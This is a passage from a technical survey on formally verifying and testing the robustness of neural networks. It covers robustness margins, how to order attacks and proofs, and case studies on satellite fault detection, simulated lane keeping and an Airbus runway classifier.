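The distribution of critical radii across many images gives more information than robust accuracy at one radius. Two models with 90% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.01 may have very different robust accuracy at 0.02. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, reduces this distribution to one number. An engineer chooses an acceptable failure share, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is then the radius at which 95% of correctly classified inputs are still robust.

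In their experiments, they needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin. At 2.8 hours per image, that takes more than three weeks of processor time. The number fell to 100 when they assumed that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues found support for this assumption in 11 of their 12 ordinarily trained digit classifiers. But it failed for most of the networks they had trained on adversarial examples, so it is least reliable for models that developers have tried to make robust.

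Bracketing is useful for comparing models or for finding how far a model's robustness exceeds its requirement. If the requirement fixes the radius, one query per input is enough.

### Choosing regions instead of single inputs

The perturbation sets so far have all been centred on individual test inputs. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, instead use the data to find larger regions in which the label ought to stay the same. They adapt k-means, a standard method that divides data into k groups of nearby points:

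1. Set k to the number of labels and divide the labelled data into k clusters.
2. Check whether all the points in each cluster have the same label.
3. Divide any mixed cluster again, with k equal to the number of labels in it.
4. Repeat until every cluster has a single label.

Each cluster has a centre and a radius, which is the distance from the centre to the cluster's farthest point. A verifier then checks whether the network gives the expected label throughout a region around the centre. Points near the cluster's edge may lie where data are sparse and labels change, so it isn't always reasonable to require the same label throughout the cluster. Grese and Pasareanu recommend searching for the largest radius within which the verifier can prove the label, as in the bracketing method, and using that as the safe region.

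A proof for a region found by clustering covers any future input that falls inside it, even if no test input is close by. Clustering does not depend on the network, so the same regions can be used to compare several models.

Some regions fail because the network confuses one particular pair of labels. Gopinath and colleagues therefore check each wrong label separately, and they call robustness against a single wrong label "targeted robustness". In their example, it may be tolerable for a car's network to mistake a green traffic light for yellow, but it must never mistake red for green. A verifier might prove that no input in a region of red lights gets the label "green", even though some get "yellow". With five labels, each region requires up to four such proofs. On digit classifiers and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the method found some regions that were safe against every wrong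 label and others that were safe only against specific ones.

The shared label is evidence only about the points in the data. A different label might be correct for a counterexample elsewhere in the region, so someone who knows the application has to examine it.

The method suits systems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five, better than it suits classifiers of large images. Two photographs of the same car can differ by almost the full pixel range wherever one shows bright sky and the other a dark tree. An ∞-norm region that contains both photographs would therefore include images of almost anything, and no useful classifier could give them all the same label.

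### Should proof or testing come first?

Two papers from the Confiance.ai programme recommend different procedures, although Awadid is an author of both. Awadid and Robert recommend testing, with formal evaluation added where it is feasible. Khedher and colleagues start with formal evaluation, and use adversarial attacks instead if the model is too complex or the data have too many dimensions. If the attacks succeed, a third stage applies defences, such as training on noisy copies of the data.

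The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Khedher and colleagues themselves advise starting with attacks when formal evaluation takes a lot of computing time. They consider it too early for proofs if the attacks succeed, and say the developers should improve the model first. Neither paper compares how long the two orders take. Khedher and colleagues leave applying their procedure to industrial cases for future work, and note that methods for time series are not yet advanced enough.

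Awadid and Robert's three feasibility conditions help to decide whether an evaluator can start with proof.

In aviation, people who rely on an evaluation are increasingly likely to accept a formal proof, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning recommends formal methods as one way to show compliance. A factory manager who wants to know how many welds an inspection system will misjudge next month may find a measured error rate more useful.

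A verifier must support both the model and the perturbation. Marabou, for example, could not express haze until DeepCert extended it. If a model is available only through an online service, an ordinary verifier cannot analyse it because it needs the weights, but an attack can work with the outputs alone.

**Dimension of the data.** More inputs usually make proofs harder, although the network's structure and training matter too.

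Awadid and Robert add that some models have no formal specification, which leaves only testing.

Starting with formal verification makes sense when the network is small, a suitable verifier exists and the developers trained the model to be easy to verify. If the verifier proves the model robust for every input, attacks within the same perturbation sets can't find a failure. Starting with testing makes sense for an early version that probably has many faults, for a large network, or when the engineer is not yet sure that the requirement is right. A few successful attacks can reveal within minutes that the perturbation set includes images that no human could recognise.

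### Times from an Airbus study

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) measured what each step contributes. The networks it tested estimate the stress in parts of an aircraft from the loads on it, replacing a much slower physical simulation. Airlines could use such estimates to plan maintenance for each aircraft instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet. The networks are research prototypes with two hidden layers, 216 inputs and 81 outputs.

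Because the outputs are numbers, the requirement limits how much they may change. When each load varies by up to 5%, a predicted stress with a magnitude above 10 may change by at most 5%, and a smaller one by at most 1. The fixed limit is needed because 5% of a stress close to zero would allow almost no change. A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

Airbus had previously checked stability by random sampling around each point, which was slow and incomplete with so many inputs. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced it with three steps:

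1. Projected gradient descent tries to push each output above its upper limit or below its lower one.
2. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, tries to prove the points for which the attack failed.
3. Mixed-integer programming, a complete method, settles the rest, with a limit of 300 seconds per point.

They ran this for 1,000 test points on one Apple M2 Pro computer. The table shows two of their five networks, which differ in the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

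| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points refuted by attack | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Points left for mixed-integer programming, all proved | 4 | 23 |
| Time for mixed-integer programming alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| Time for CROWN, then mixed-integer programming | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for attack, then mixed-integer programming | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |

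The three steps together were 16 times as fast as the complete method alone for the first network and 3.4 times as fast for the second. No query reached the time limit, so the shares of stable points, 55.8% and 55.2%, are exact.

Without the attack, running CROWN before mixed-integer programming saved no time on the first network. CROWN removed 554 points, but mixed-integer programming begins with a similar bound calculation and could settle nearly all of those quickly by itself. Of the 446 points that remained, 442 were unstable, and the solver had to search for a counterexample to each. When included, the attack found counterexamples for all 442 in about 11 seconds.

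For the second network, the last 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds, or about 13 seconds each. Longer training had made CROWN less effective without making the network more stable.

The attack found every unstable point in both networks, which won't always happen. The paper expects counterexamples to become harder to find, and running times to rise, as Airbus makes the networks more stable. Nearly half the points in this study were easy to refute, so the same three steps would save less time on a model with few failures.

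The researchers also questioned the requirement, because almost all the violations concerned stresses above 10 in size and some of the 81 outputs were much easier to attack than others. They suggest investigating looser limits, which structural engineers would have to justify. Airbus has released the software for the procedure, which ANITI (2024) lists as the open-source library Airobas.

#### Which step should go first?

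The measured times suggest that a different order would have been faster. Suppose an attack takes a seconds per input and refutes a share f of the inputs, while an incomplete verifier takes b seconds and proves a share r. Starting with the attack costs a + (1 − f)b per input, and starting with the verifier costs b + (1 − r)a. The attack should therefore go first if

a/f < b/r.

The two methods can be compared by the time each takes per input it settles. For the 2-epoch network, this is 24 milliseconds for the attack and 6 milliseconds for CROWN. If the attack takes equally long on every point, running CROWN first would reduce the time for these two steps from about 13 seconds to about 8. Ducoffe and colleagues mention this order as an option but don't include it in their table of times.

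Five seconds hardly matter here, and on larger models the comparison can easily reverse. If an incomplete verifier takes 2 seconds per image and proves 10% of them, it spends an average of 20 seconds per image it settles. An attack that takes 0.5 seconds per image and refutes 15% spends about 3 seconds. An evaluator can measure both methods' running times and success rates on 50 inputs before choosing the order for the full test set. The complete method should almost always go last, since it takes the longest per input.

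### Attack and proof inside one tool

Some verifiers alternate between attack and proof on the same input. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, built one called Charon, which works as follows:

1. Use projected gradient descent to look for the input with the smallest margin in the perturbation set. If the margin is zero or negative, report a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, use that input to choose a proof method. Charon can enclose the network's values in boxes or zonotopes, and can use several shapes at once for a tighter fit. A smaller margin generally calls for a tighter and slower method.
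3. Try to prove the property. If this fails, cut the perturbation set in two, with the same input helping to decide where, and start again on each half.

A failed attack is still useful because it shows where the network comes closest to an error. Cutting the set helps both methods, since the shapes fit a smaller set more closely and the attack is more likely to find a counterexample that it missed in the larger one.

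Charon learns from earlier problems how to choose proof methods and cuts. Anderson and colleagues trained it on 12 properties of an ACAS Xu network and then applied it to image classifiers. It found counterexamples for 123 of 585 problems, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal, a verifier without an attack step, found none. Charon also settled 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Current verifiers are much faster than those in this 2019 comparison, but the results show how poorly a pure proof search can do on false properties.

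To guarantee that Charon finishes, Anderson and colleagues let it stop when the margin falls to a small positive number δ instead of zero. Charon may therefore report an input that comes very close to causing an error but doesn't cause one. The evaluator has to run the model on the reported input to check whether the error is real.

α,β-CROWN normally runs its steps in sequence. It starts with a gradient attack, then computes bounds for the whole perturbation set, and uses branch and bound only on the queries that are still open. Its settings also let the user run the attack after the first bounds or skip it, so an engineer can apply the a/f < b/r rule within a single tool.

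With such a tool, running a separate gradient attack first may repeat the verifier's work, but it is still worthwhile if the attack is stronger than the built-in one or runs on cheaper hardware. The rest of perturbation testing remains useful because it can estimate failure rates and cover perturbations that the engineer can't encode for the verifier, such as damage from a faulty video codec.

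## What happened when testing and verification were applied to the same system?

Researchers have combined sampling with formal verification on a satellite fault detector, a simulated self-steering car and a runway object classifier. In each case, they first had to describe real disturbances as a set that a verifier can take as input, and the value of the proofs depends largely on this step. They built the set from ten sampled perturbations for the satellite, pairs of simulated images for the car, and formulas for the runway classifier.

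### Satellite reaction wheels: a sampled envelope

A reaction wheel is a motor-driven flywheel that turns a satellite without propellant. When the motor speeds up the wheel in one direction, the satellite turns the opposite way. The wheel spins almost constantly, so its bearings wear, and wheel failures have impaired spacecraft such as Kepler and Dawn. *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that checks a few hours of speed and friction data for early signs of trouble. It runs in about a tenth of a second and was about 95% accurate on data from a Thales Alenia Space simulator.

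Longuet and colleagues wanted to prove that small disturbances in the measurements would not change the diagnosis. The algorithm distinguishes normal operation from four anomalies, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. A Python program splits the measurements wherever the friction jumps, estimates the friction in each interval, and sorts the jumps by size into two histograms. Histogram C contains upward jumps that are soon cancelled by a similar downward jump, and histogram D contains the remaining jumps. The algorithm then detects anomalies A and B by applying simple thresholds to the average friction, and detects C and D by using two small neural networks that take the histograms as input.

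Marabou can easily handle the networks, which have ten ReLUs each. But the disturbances affect the measurements, before the preprocessing, and the researchers knew of no tool that could calculate every histogram the Python program might produce from a perturbed time series. They used sampling instead:

1. Perturb the time series ten times at the chosen intensity.
2. Run the preprocessing on each version to get ten histograms.
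3. Record the lowest and highest value of each bin. These bounds form an envelope.
4. Ask Marabou whether any histogram inside the envelope gets a different label. This takes three queries, one for each of the network's other labels.

The envelope includes some histograms that can't occur and leaves out some that can. Suppose a histogram has two bins, each holding a share of the jumps, so the two values must add up to 1. If the draws produce (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6), the envelope lets each bin take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. It then includes (0.6, 0.6), which can't occur because it adds up to 1.2, and leaves out (0.7, 0.3), which the next draw might produce.

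A proof therefore covers every histogram in the envelope, including many that nobody sampled, but the network can still mislabel a perturbed time series whose histogram falls outside the envelope. A counterexample is also less conclusive than usual, because running the network on it confirms that the network mislabels that histogram, but not that any time series could produce it.

#### Are ten draws enough?

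Longuet and colleagues chose ten draws after trying several numbers. Going from 10 to 100 draws widened the envelope by only about 2% and took about nine times as long. That widening is surprisingly small. If a bin's values were normally distributed, the range of 100 draws would be 63% wider on average than the range of 10, and even with a uniform distribution it would be 20% wider. The preprocessing probably absorbs much of the noise, so that many draws give nearly the same histogram.

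But a stable width doesn't rule out a rare histogram far from the others. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study this problem for systems that change over time. They point out that a set built from samples can contain nearly all the probability and still be far from the true set, because the outcomes it misses may be unlikely but distant. They also prove that the number of samples needed to come within a given distance of every possible outcome grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving the distance takes about 4 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. Their positive results assume that a small change at the start has a limited effect on the outcome. The satellite's preprocessing may not meet that condition, since a little noise can create or hide a jump, which changes the histogram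 abruptly.

A claim about probability is easier to support. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare methods for bounding the chance that a new sample falls outside a set fitted to earlier ones. For an envelope around ten-bin histograms, which has 20 adjustable bounds, one of the formulas they discuss gives no guarantee from ten draws. With 95% confidence, it limits the chance to about 27% from 100 draws and to 5% from about 550. Keeping the envelope and checking it on new draws takes far fewer draws. If 59 new perturbed versions all fall inside, the chance that another falls outside is at most 5%, with the same confidence.

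These formulas require random draws, so they don't apply to a steady drift or a change of scale, which involve no randomness. For these perturbations, Longuet and colleagues built the envelope from a series of fixed intensities, for example from half the maximum up to the maximum.

#### What the verifier found

The researchers checked only time series that the algorithm had classified correctly, and they raised the perturbation intensity in steps to find where they could no longer prove robustness. They compared most perturbations at similar signal-to-noise ratios, so that one kind of noise didn't look worse just because it was stronger.

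| Perturbation | Possible cause | Effect on the share of series proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Measurement error | Much less harmful than the other two kinds of noise |
| Gaussian noise | Measurement error | More harmful than uniform noise |
| Poisson noise | Measurement error | The most harmful of the three |
| Linear trend | A sensor that slowly drifts | No radical change |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% | Communication problems | No radical change for most labels |
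| Amplitude scaling | Readings too high or too low by a fixed percentage | Strong effect above 2% |

Many of the failures changed the urgency level. For example, Marabou found a histogram that changed the label from C1 to C2 within the envelope produced by Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the signal's amplitude. Both labels warn the ground station of the same fault, so Longuet and colleagues merged the three urgency levels and counted a failure only when an anomaly became "no anomaly" or the reverse.

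All the results improved when the urgency levels were merged. The networks had seemed very sensitive to amplitude scaling but now appeared quite robust to it. The failures that remained under scaling were more often missed anomalies than false alarms, and missed anomalies are more dangerous. Under strong Poisson noise, the share of anomalies that the networks could miss rose to as much as 100%. Merging the levels also hides some important errors, because urgency determines how quickly the ground station has to react. A prediction that changes from C3 to C1 could delay the response to a wheel that is about to fail.

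None of these proofs covers the whole diagnosis, because the algorithm checks some thresholds before it uses the networks. A disturbance that raises the average friction could trigger a diagnosis of anomaly A or B, and the networks would then never process the histograms.

Longuet and colleagues also proved results that don't depend on sampled perturbations. They looked for regions in which the network always gives the same label. The network labels a histogram C1 whenever each bin is below a fixed limit and the sum of the bins' values, each multiplied by its bin's position, is between 1.32 and 1.83. They found similar regions for C3 and for "no C", but none for C2 or any level of anomaly D.

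The C1 region leaves out 11% of the C1 histograms in the data, and the "no C" region leaves out 1.3% of the "no C" histograms. A satellite could check each new histogram against these limits and report whether a proof covers its label. The researchers chose the regions from data, but an unrepresentative sample would only make a region less useful, without making its proof false.

### Simulated steering: every blend of two images

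Fog, darkness and low sun change a camera image in ways that are hard to capture in a formula. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used the driving simulator CARLA to render the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in degraded ones, with the camera in exactly the same place. If x₀ is the clear image and x₁ the degraded one, their perturbation set is

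x(s) = x₀ + s(x₁ − x₀), for every s from 0 to 1.

At s = 0.5, every pixel is halfway between its two values. A box large enough to contain both images would also contain countless images that no camera could produce. The blend has only one unknown, the strength s, so it excludes most of those images and is much easier to verify.

Earlier work had used the same kind of set. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes a clear image of a handwritten digit and a foggy one, treats the line between them as every possible amount of fog, and changes the network so that it classifies every image on the line correctly. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) is more flexible. It trains a generator on examples of altered images and defines the perturbation set as everything the generator can produce within a limited range of settings.

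Ghalan and colleagues tried other sources before settling on paired renders. A standard formula for fog reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. Paired photographs of real roads came from separate drives, so the viewpoint and scene changed along with the weather. They had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element, which two fixed images can't represent.

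#### From steering error to lane departure

The networks take a camera image and output a steering angle, while a separate controller holds the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph). For each of two roads, the researchers trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

| Road | Training | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 |
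| Highway | Mixed | 15,456 |
| Urban arterial | Clear only | 50,944 |
| Urban arterial | Mixed | 101,888 |

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves a centred car (3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres on each side. To turn this distance into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues use a simple model of a car's motion. A small, constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves the car sideways by

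y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L = 3.005 metres is the distance between the axles. They call T the reaction horizon: how long an error is assumed to last before the car either corrects it or leaves its lane. With T = 1.85 seconds, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres.

The researchers fitted T to driving data. They chose 1.85 seconds to match the steering error at which laps on the highway began to leave the lane, then used the same value on the arterial.

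A brief steering error does little harm, so the model is certified for a condition if its average error along the road stays within 0.84 degrees, even when each camera position has its own value of s. On the arterial, the researchers took 133 positions, about 1.6 seconds of driving apart, and used CROWN to bound how far the steering at each one could move from the network's output on the clear image. To tighten the bounds, they cut the range of s into 16 pieces. With only four, the bound for one case was 7% over the limit. One case takes a few minutes on a graphics card, about as long as driving it in the simulator.

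Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions would make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive. Finding the worst one takes far fewer runs because the criterion is an average, so its highest value is the average of the highest values at each position. An engineer could run the network on ten blends at each position, 1,330 runs in all, and know the worst result among all 10¹³³ combinations within seconds. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between those ten. A method from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) could remove the looseness of the bounds, since it divides the line between two inputs into pieces on which a ReLU network is exactly linear.

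#### Agreement with the driven laps

The researchers also drove each model for three laps in each condition, always at full strength.

| Road and model | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
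| Arterial, clear-trained | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

The proofs and the laps agree in 10 of these 12 cases, and no model that left its lane was certified. (Four further cases, in clear conditions, are certified trivially because the clear image is the reference.)

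This evidence is weaker than it looks because the highway results helped to set the criterion, so some agreement with them was to be expected. The researchers fitted T on the highway, and they dropped their first criterion, the largest error at any single position, because it rejected models that drove cleanly. Only the arterial results test the finished criterion on a new road, and they agree with it in 4 of 6 cases. A much simpler rule, that a model can handle only the conditions it was trained on, is right in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of that success was guaranteed, because the researchers verified a model only after it had driven successfully in its training conditions.

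#### The worst case between two captured images

A ReLU network's output along a line of blended images is made of straight segments, so it can rise and then fall. Suppose the steering error, as a multiple of the limit, is

2.4s − 4 × ReLU(s − 0.5).

The error is 0 on the clear image and 0.4 at full strength, so the model passes at both ends. At s = 0.5 the ReLU is still inactive and the error is 1.2, which is over the limit. In a real network, one group of units might respond to even light fog, while a second group that counteracts the first becomes active only in thick fog.

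Ghalan and colleagues found this pattern in the clear-trained model on the arterial. The errors in the table are multiples of the limit, and the same strength was applied along the whole road.

| Condition | Error at full strength | Strength with the largest error | Error at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1.87 |

The car left its lane on every lap, although an evaluator who calculated the error only for the two captured images would have certified the model in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the model failed on inputs between the test cases.

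The laps don't support that explanation, because the researchers drove them at full strength, where the calculated error is within the limit. The car left its lane in 100% fog, so an error at 41% fog can't be the cause. Something else was, and the criterion didn't detect it, possibly because it averages the error. If the error were ten times the limit at ten consecutive positions, or about 16 seconds of driving, and zero elsewhere, the average over 133 positions would be only 0.75 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues plan to drive at the intermediate strengths, which is necessary to find out whether they are dangerous.

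The fog result also depends on the fitted horizon. The steering limit is proportional to 1/T², so a horizon of 1.8 seconds instead of 1.85 would raise the limit by about 6% and put the 1.01 below it. The low-sun result would hold for any horizon above about 1.35 seconds.

The two disagreements on the arterial have a different cause. In fog and at night, no single strength takes the mixed-trained model over the limit. But if the strength can change from one position to the next, the average error reaches 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The researchers found specific sequences of strengths that produce these errors, so a tighter verifier would not have certified the model either. Real fog varies along a road, but it would have to thicken and thin at just the right places to push the steering the same way every time. Both errors would fall below the limit with a horizon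 of 1.5 seconds, roughly the time a driver takes to react to a surprise. Ghalan and colleagues report that their highway verdicts hold across a range of horizons that includes 1.5 seconds, but they make no such claim for the arterial.

Certification is also a poor indicator of how much room the car has left. In low sun, the mixed-trained model was certified on the arterial even though it used up the entire 0.668 metres. At night it wasn't certified, even though it never strayed more than 0.30 metres. One reason is that the proof measures only the change from the network's clear-weather steering. This model already strays by up to 0.40 metres in clear conditions, so a disturbance may need to add only 0.27 metres to push the car out of its lane, but the criterion allows it to add the full 0.668.

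A half-strength blend also differs from fog of half the density, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Suppose that in full fog a nearby lane marking keeps 81% of its contrast and a distant one keeps 1%. At half the density, the standard fog formula gives the square roots of these shares, so the markings keep 90% and 10%. A blend matches the first figure at s = 0.53 and the second at s = 0.91, so no single strength matches both. The proof covers every blend, but it may not cover any real fog between the two endpoints.

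The study used one simulator, one camera and a constant speed. The researchers excluded the arterial's two intersections, where a conventional controller took over. They trained 16 more mixed-condition models for the arterial and tested them over 83 laps against a stricter standard, but none passed. They attribute the difference between the roads to the arterial's tighter curves, the sharpest of which have radii of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 metres on the highway.

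*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead replaces the camera with a learned model that generates images from the vehicle's position. A verifier can then analyse the camera, network and vehicle together, for example during emergency braking. This method does not need a fitted reaction horizon, but its result depends on how closely the generated images match those of the real camera. The researchers measure this match on images they kept out of training.

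### The Airbus runway classifier: sets defined by formulas

The earliest of the three studies relied least on sampling. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, researchers from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus examined a prototype classifier that could help pilots notice obstacles while taxiing. It labels a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels "aircraft", "vehicle", "person" or "negative" (no object). It has about 8,000 ReLUs and correctly classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%). The images come from videos of real flights, but Airbus doesn't intend to use this network in a product.

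The researchers examined three kinds of change to images with pixel values from 0 to 1: noise, which changes each pixel independently; a brightness shift, which raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount; and a contrast change, which multiplies every pixel's distance from a fixed average of 0.2585 by the same factor. A contrast change of up to 10% allows any factor from 0.9 to 1.1.

They encoded brightness and contrast as an extra input layer and ran Marabou on the result. A single query can vary brightness and noise together, but not contrast and noise, because the contrast factor would multiply pixel values that are themselves uncertain, and Marabou requires linear constraints.

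#### Fewer queries

The researchers wanted results for five noise levels combined with six brightness levels, with zero as the lowest level of each. That makes a grid of 30 cells for every image. They avoided most of the queries by using the fact that larger perturbation sets contain the smaller ones:

1. Start with the highest noise level and no brightness change.
2. If Marabou finds a counterexample, every greater brightness change at that noise level fails too. Mark those cells and move to the next lower noise level.
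3. If Marabou finds a proof, every lower noise level at that brightness is safe too. Mark those cells and move to the next higher brightness level.
4. Continue until the path leaves the grid.

Each answer removes the rest of a row or column, so the path takes at most 10 queries instead of 30. When a query times out, the method can't draw either conclusion and has to search further. The researchers called Marabou 13,231 times, or about 12 times per image, and deduced 59% of the results without a query. A binary search over nine levels took 3,915 calls and avoided 62% of the queries.

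The same shortcut would be unsafe for tests at single intensities, as DeepCert's truck example showed.

#### The results

The table shows how many correctly classified images had each result when only one perturbation applies. The noise and brightness rows cover 1,097 images, because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time.

| Perturbation | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise up to 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
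| Noise up to 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness up to 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness up to 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast up to 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that the classifier is considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Their charts show only the share of images proven robust, which is 21% for noise of 0.05. The true share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%, because almost half the images are undecided. The conclusion still holds for brightness. Even if every undecided image were robust, 30% would fail under noise of 0.05, compared with 13% under a brightness change ten times as large.

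But the noise set lets 1,024 pixels vary separately, while the brightness set has only one unknown. The study didn't test random noise, so its results don't show how often ordinary sensor noise would cause an error.

Running an attack first would probably have saved time here too. At a noise level of 0.05, Marabou took an average of 315 seconds per proof and 51 seconds per counterexample, so finding counterexamples for the 325 refuted images took more than four and a half hours in total.

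The formulas need to be checked against how the camera behaves. The brightness formula has no cap, so a pixel at 0.8 can rise to 1.3, although a camera would record 1.0. For large brightness changes, some counterexamples may be images that the camera could not produce, and the proofs don't cover the saturated images that it would produce.

### What proof added to testing

| System | What each proof covers | What has to be true for it to matter in use |
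|---|---|---|
| Reaction wheels | Every histogram in the envelope | Ten draws represent the effect of the disturbance |
| Steering | Every blend at every captured position | The blends resemble real conditions, and the average error and fitted horizon predict lane departure |
| Runway classifier | Every image that the formula allows | The formula matches what the camera records |

The reaction-wheel proofs extended the analysis from ten sampled histograms to every combination of bin values within their range. How much this adds is uncertain, because nobody has measured how often real perturbed series fall outside that range, or how many of the counterexamples could occur. Running the full algorithm on a few hundred new perturbed series would help show how often they fall outside it, and would also test the preprocessing and thresholds that the proofs leave out.

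In the steering study, verification drew attention to intermediate strengths at which the researchers hadn't run driving tests. Testing at closely spaced strengths could have done the same, since the set has only one unknown at each position. Similarly, a tester who tried 100 levels of brightness or contrast per image would probably have found most of the failures that verification found in the runway classifier, although only a proof can rule out a narrow band of failures between two levels.

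The noise proofs for the runway classifier are different because no test could cover every combination of changes to 1,024 independently varying pixels. For 235 images, Marabou proved that no noise pattern up to 0.05 would change the classification, including any that an attacker might design. These proofs were also among the most computationally demanding results in the three studies, and Marabou could neither prove nor disprove robustness for almost half of the images at that noise level.

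## Why can a verified model still fail in use?

Marabou's 235 noise proofs for the runway classifier apply to a mathematical function, 235 chosen images and one formula for noise. An aircraft would run the classifier as a program on a particular chip, using new images with disturbances that the formula may not describe. Any of these differences could cause a failure that the proofs don't rule out.

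### The perturbation set may not match the disturbance

MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly. Ladner and colleagues give a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements it covers. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 queries and refuted 6. Those are good results for a verifier, but a robot rolling over a carpet would shake its camera much more than in these examples.

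The MetaRoom sets also include impossible images, because each query lets every pixel vary independently between the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. One pixel can therefore have its value from the start of the movement while its neighbour has its value from the end.

Verification can find counterexamples among images that no camera would record. If developers then shrink the perturbation radius until the proofs succeed, they may exclude more of the real disturbances.

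A perturbation can look realistic and still model the disturbance poorly, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their fog formula. Engineers should therefore compare both the images and the network's outputs under real and modelled disturbances. They can also directly measure what the proof misses by recording real disturbances and counting how many fall outside the perturbation set.

Further perturbation testing can detect disturbances that the proof omitted if the testers use recordings from where the model will be used. If they generate the test images with the formula that defined the proof, the tests will omit the same disturbances.

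### New inputs fall outside the proved neighbourhoods

Suppose a verifier proves that a 32-by-32 colour photograph keeps its label within a radius of 8 levels, and the camera then takes a second photograph of the same motionless scene. If sensor noise has a standard deviation of 3 levels, the differences between corresponding values have a standard deviation of about 4.2 levels. Well over a hundred of the 3,072 values will typically differ by more than 8 levels, so the second photograph is outside the perturbation set around the first, and a photograph of a different scene is much further away.

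Verified accuracy on a test set is a statistical estimate of verified accuracy in use. If a verifier verifies 620 of 1,000 test images, and those images are a random sample of what the system will meet, we can say with 95% confidence that it could verify between about 59% and 65% of future images. If the developers collected the test images in summer, the estimate doesn't apply to winter images.

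The draft of part 3 of the ISO/IEC series requires evaluators to keep collecting data that represent the system's actual use and to check robustness on these data against the original thresholds. The higher the risk, the more often they should do this. If the network continues to learn in operation, they must assess its robustness on both the new and the earlier data.

A system could also run a fast verifier on every input it receives. In the Airbus study, CROWN took only a few milliseconds per point. But nobody knows the right label of a new input in advance, so the proof would show only that the model's prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

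Testing can detect this gap well because it can use fresh inputs from operation, which the proofs don't cover. Testers can perturb these inputs as before, but they need someone to label the originals if they want to measure whether the model's predictions are correct as well as whether they stay the same.

### A stable answer can be wrong

A proof of local robustness around a mislabelled image guarantees the same mistake throughout the perturbation set. A proof can also guarantee a mistake when the classifier labels the original image correctly. Suppose a photograph of a sound weld shows metal at a uniform grey level of 120, and the perturbation radius is 8. The perturbation set includes an image in which a thin line of pixels falls to 112 and the rest rise to 128, showing a crack 16 levels darker than the metal around it. If a verifier proves that the classifier answers "OK" over the whole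 set, it also proves that the classifier misses this crack.

A larger radius is therefore not always better. If inspectors need to find cracks that are 10 levels darker than the metal, the radius around a sound weld has to be below 5. Above that, the requirement forces the classifier to ignore the cracks it is supposed to detect.

Testing the model on labelled photographs of faint cracks can reveal this problem, but just comparing its answers before and after a perturbation can't, because the answer stays the same.

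### The deployed network computes different numbers

Verifiers usually reason about a network that computes with real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result that rounds back to 16,777,216. In this format,

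(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, but (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both sums give 1. A sum can therefore depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. A graphics card splits long sums among many processors, so the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of images in a batch, and even from one run to the next.

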